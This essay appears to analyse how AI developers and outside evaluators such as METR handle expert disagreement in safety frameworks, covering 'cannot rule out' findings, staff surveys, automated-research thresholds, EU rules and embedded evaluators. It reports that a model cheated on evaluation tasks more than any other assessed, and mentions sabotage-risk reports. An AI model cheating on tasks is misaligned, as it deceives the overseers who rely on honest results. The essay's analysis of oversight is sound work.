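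Anthropic has weakened the link between thresholds and action. Under its earlier policy, the company would stop training a model that passed a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced it with more flexible responses. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay a model only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

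### Who decides, and where dissent goes

Anthropic's in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks outside experts for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors.

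An employee who thinks the draft understates a risk can therefore get that view to the people who oversee the chief executive. But the policy doesn't require anyone to count how many employees share it, or to publish the internal comments. It also gives the final decision to two people without a rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

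Outside reviewers have a clearer duty to say whether they disagree with any key claim in the report, and they must explain why. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days of receiving the report, but can make its decision before they finish. It may also give different sections to different reviewers, so two reviewers might never assess the same claim, and readers would not learn whether they would have agreed.

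Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if it has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide alone that the second condition is met. The first depends on the company's own conclusion, so if Anthropic's experts think that a model is below the threshold and outsiders suspect that it is above, the policy doesn't guarantee the review that would bring out the disagreement. The trust can still request one, and Anthropic has also invited reviews voluntarily.

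OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's description of this process doesn't mention minority recommendations. If five members wanted to release a model and four wanted more tests, the leadership could receive a recommendation to release it without learning how close the vote was.

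Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before general release of a model that has reached a critical level. A company governance body must find the argument adequate. Outsiders see the approval but not the range of opinion behind it.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Developers often avoid having to declare that a model has crossed a threshold by making a "cannot rule out" finding, which means that the evidence does not show the model to be below the threshold. Suppose a developer adds safeguards unless its assessors put the chance that a model is above the threshold at less than 5%. Different panels of assessors could lead it to the same "cannot rule out" finding.

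| Answers from ten assessors | Average | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| All say 20% | 20% | Cannot rule out |
| Eight say 1%, two say 96% | 20% | Cannot rule out |
| All decline to give a number because the tests are too weak | None | Cannot rule out |
| All say 94% | 94% | Cannot rule out |

The finding describes the evidence, not the assessors' opinions. It can come from assessors who agree that they are unsure or from assessors who confidently disagree. A panel that is almost certain the model is dangerous could also report it, although most readers would probably take the words to mean that danger is a remote possibility.

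The developer adds safeguards in all four cases, so the differences between them mainly affect what it does next. As with the dam, the assessors who declined need better tests, while the eight and the two need to find the premise they disagree on. If all ten say 94%, the developer should probably stop paying for tests and work on the safeguards.

The finding becomes less informative as models improve. Everyone can agree that a weak model is below the threshold when it fails the developer's tests, but once a model passes them all, assessors have to rely on judgment. In a February 2026 note on its policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out one of its AI research thresholds with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments are the most likely to differ between assessors.

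### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include protections against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was then in force. Since October 2024, the policy had required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and otherwise to act as though the model might be above it.

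Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. It called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. In one trial reported in the model's system card, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at the lower safeguard level.

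Anthropic did not publish a count of its experts' opinions, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts were all unsure about Opus 4 or disagreed with each other. The uncertainty persisted into February 2026, when TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* reported the company's view that the available biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy had not produced a consensus on how risky particular models were. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would help persuade others to act, but a threshold was little help when nobody could show that a model had crossed it.

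Anthropic also made disagreement about its AI research threshold matter less by promising the required safeguard in advance. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a detailed analysis of the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but had already promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the report was due either way. This approach works when the required safeguard is a document, but it would be harder to accept if crossing the threshold meant withholding a model from customers.

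OpenAI has used precautionary ratings in a similar way. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating for cybersecurity. These ratings let the company avoid a long dispute, but they make its record harder to check. Suppose a developer rates ten models High, four because the tests were clear and six as a precaution, and later evidence shows that five of the ten were below the threshold. A critic could count five mistakes, though the developer may never have claimed that those five were above it. Printing the reason next to each rating would prevent this confusion.

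Such a finding can change within weeks, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on "expert assessments" and several days of internal evaluations. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

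OpenAI thus went from "cannot rule out" to a definite rating in 25 days. The experts may all have been unsure on 7 August and been convinced by later tests. Alternatively, some may have been convinced from the start, and either won over the rest or still disagreed with them when the leadership decided. The announcements are consistent with all of these possibilities. Knowing which happened would help a government prepare for the next such model, because if a few experts recognised the capability early, it would be worth finding out how.

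Announcing early did have an advantage over waiting for agreement, because Critical models need safeguards during development and OpenAI could have worked without them for a month while assessors argued in private. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by 19 August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, so it could add a rule for cases where assessors disagree.

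### Staff surveys and a missing answer

Anthropic has published something close to a tally of opinions on whether its models can automate AI research. An earlier version of its policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. As its automated tests became too easy, the company surveyed employees who used the models.

| Model | Question | Answers |
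|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | None of 16 said yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Can it already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer? | 1 of 18 said yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Could it do so after three months of work on its tools? | 4 of 18 gave it a 50% chance |

These counts come from the two models' system cards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that it expected the numbers to fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model. That is reasonable, since people could differ over what "replace" means, and a conversation may show that a yes and a no describe the same abilities. But the company has to question both groups. If it talks only to those who said yes, the count can only go down, and an employee who hears from the safety team after giving an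 unusual answer may feel pressed to change it.

The samples are also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, their unanimous "no" would be statistically compatible with about one in six of its staff saying yes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. If that person had answered yes, the survey would have recorded a dissent instead of a unanimous no. The policy gives no rule for abstentions, so whoever summarises the survey decides how to treat them.

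Since then, Anthropic has changed the threshold. It is now reached if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The employee who thought Mythos Preview could replace a beginner was therefore not saying it had reached the new threshold. Anyone comparing surveys over time needs to check that the question has stayed the same.

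Staff answers can also appear to contradict other evidence when the two measure different things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled. Both estimates could be right. Anthropic's policy says that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, because research may also have to wait for other things, such as computing power.

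### One model, three time horizons

Published numbers for one model can differ because of the scoring method, even when experts don't disagree. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring rule.

The rule matters a great deal for Sol. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports METR's finding that Sol cheats more than any other public model METR has assessed. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 20.

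| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 50 of 80, or 62.5% |
| As success | 70 of 100, or 70% |

The three figures in this invented example measure different things, so one person can calculate them all and believe them all. A panel would have nothing to resolve by exchanging reasons, and averaging the figures would be pointless. A company that wants to know whether the model can do honest research would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what the model might achieve by breaking rules would not want to discard those attempts.

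People can still disagree about which figure to compare with a threshold. If a framework required safeguards above 60%, this model would need them under two of the three scoring rules. The developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results, just as Delphi researchers should set their cut-offs for consensus in advance.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

As a trial in 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with two reviews of the report, one internal and one by METR. METR (2025) saw an unredacted draft of the internal review, written by a separate team at Anthropic, before completing its own. This gave METR better information but made the two reviews less independent. The trial still gave readers more than the current policy guarantees, since Anthropic no longer has to publish internal criticism.

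METR's review of the February 2026 report was a more serious challenge. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, and METR found this inadequately supported. It objected to the survey, and also said the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model wasn't capable enough.

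Anthropic and METR both thought the risk was very low, so a tally of conclusions would have counted them as agreeing. But METR disputed how well the evidence supported that conclusion, as the minority did on bisphenol A. If the next model did better in METR's tests, METR would lose its reason for accepting a conclusion of "very low", while Anthropic's argument would look as strong as before.

METR also kept a record of the disagreement as Anthropic revised its text. It reviewed both the original report and the changes it expected, and recommended that readers refer to its review of the original. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate in the updated version. METR (2026) had likewise published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the earlier sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with an appendix on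 the differences. If a developer revises its report after criticism and only the last review remains, readers may think the two sides agreed all along.

### Had Anthropic's models crossed the line?

The next dispute concerned the threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic considers it met when it observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, with a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods. At twice that rate, two years' progress happens in one, multiplying effective scale by 81 (9 × 9).

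In February Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but its second risk report, published in August 2026, put it at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic said this with "noticeably less conviction", partly because its best tests had become too easy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic did not believe its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year, and that it invited METR to examine the claim. Four METR researchers investigated for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November.

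| Source | Period | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | Models up to mid-July | Threshold not reached, risk low |
| METR's review of that report | Models of 15 July | Plausible that they had crossed the threshold, risk low |
| METR's wider investigation | October | Progress about twice as fast as a year earlier, possibly 1.3 to 3 times |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR, from reading the investigation | November | Threshold apparently crossed |

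METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, which may be compatible with Anthropic's statement that it doesn't believe they had. Someone who gives a 30% chance that they had could consistently say both. Anthropic and METR disagree only if they hold incompatible probabilities, and readers can't tell METR's probability from the word "plausible". Cotra's judgment is firmer, but it rests on data that go beyond July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as saying that, as far as she could tell from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed".

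METR's numbers help explain why people could reach different verdicts from the same report. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, its models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. In terms of the policy's example, 1.9 times the normal rate would multiply effective scale by 65 in a year, short of the threshold of 81, while the ends of the interval would give 27 and about 470. An assessor who goes by the best estimate would say that the models were just below the threshold, but one who wants to be confident that they were below it could not say so.

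The baseline is another difficulty. The policy compares current progress with a period when AI contributed little to research. If AI was already helping noticeably before October 2025, METR's comparison would understate the acceleration as the policy defines it. Anthropic had also clarified the threshold in July 2026. Under that clarification, the threshold would not be crossed if AI merely kept progress at its usual rate when it would otherwise have slowed by half, even though researchers would be advancing twice as fast as they would without AI. Two assessors who agreed on every number could therefore disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed if only one of them had read the clarification.

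Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that most of the reasoning behind this figure is missing from the public version. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

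METR's verdict doesn't oblige Anthropic to act. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic itself determines that it is, and there is no category for a model that a reviewer thinks may have crossed it. An alert threshold like Google DeepMind's would handle such disagreements better, since "plausibly above" could be enough to start preparations while the dispute over 1.9 and 2 remained unresolved. Anthropic's policy does mention that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible.

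### What the European Union asks for

Developers can also show a regulator that they meet the AI Act's safety duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires a developer to leave a safety margin below its own limits to account for the limitations and uncertainties of its assessment and safeguards. The Code's examples include tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Disagreement among assessors seems a good reason for a wider margin, but the developer still has to choose how to apply it. For example, with a limit of 60 and a margin of 10, the developer must act at a score of 50. If five assessors put a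 model at 40 and five put it at 55, the average is 47.5, so a developer that uses the average can go ahead even though half of its assessors place the model inside the margin.

Developers must normally also have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody suitable. Their report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must include any available reports from the outside evaluators and justify the decision to go ahead. The AI Office can therefore compare the two accounts. An evaluator's disagreement doesn't itself block a release, but the AI Office can ask questions and has legal powers that METR lacks.

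The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the alert doesn't by itself restrict the model, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if every alert took a product off the market. That is a reason to let a fairly small minority of the experts issue an alert.

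The Act leaves the procedure for alerts to separate implementing rules. The Act itself does not require an alert to include a vote count or a minority's reasons, although the panel can add any information it considers relevant. Including both would help the AI Office, because officials might ask the developer for more data if the minority thought the evidence was too thin, but not if it thought the data showed the model was safe.

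### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like" access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

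Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the terms of METR's evaluation of Claude models. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but not to data about users, legal matters or model design. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish, but it can ask for redactions in a limited set of categories agreed beforehand. Other evaluators will fall into three tiers, with different access and different rules on whether they need permission to publish.

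If the embedded team concludes that a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic's experts disagree, the team can argue its case inside the company before the decision, which an outside reviewer who receives a finished report cannot do. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The evaluators can then publish their disagreement, but they can't veto the decision, and the company doesn't have to keep the model under stricter safeguards while the dispute continues.

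Publication can still put pressure on a company, since employees, customers and legislators will read that its own invited experts disagree. But the published version may omit the evidence. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended on them. Readers could therefore learn that the redacted material mattered, but couldn't judge it for themselves. They had to decide whom to trust, like the officials who receive only a tally from the intelligence agencies.

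The evaluators' independence has limits too. Anthropic requires that they hold no shares in the company, but Mother Jones points out that companies still decide whether to grant access. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a firm whose cooperation it needs. An evaluator that disagrees too often might worry that it won't be invited back. A law or a long fixed contract could protect it by preventing the company from ending access after an unwelcome finding.

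Members of an embedded team may also disagree with each other. METR gave one joint answer about the July models, "plausible", which could be every member's view or a compromise between some who thought the threshold had been crossed and others who did not. With six evaluators, METR could easily print each one's probability next to the joint conclusion, and Anthropic could do the same for the experts who draft its reports.
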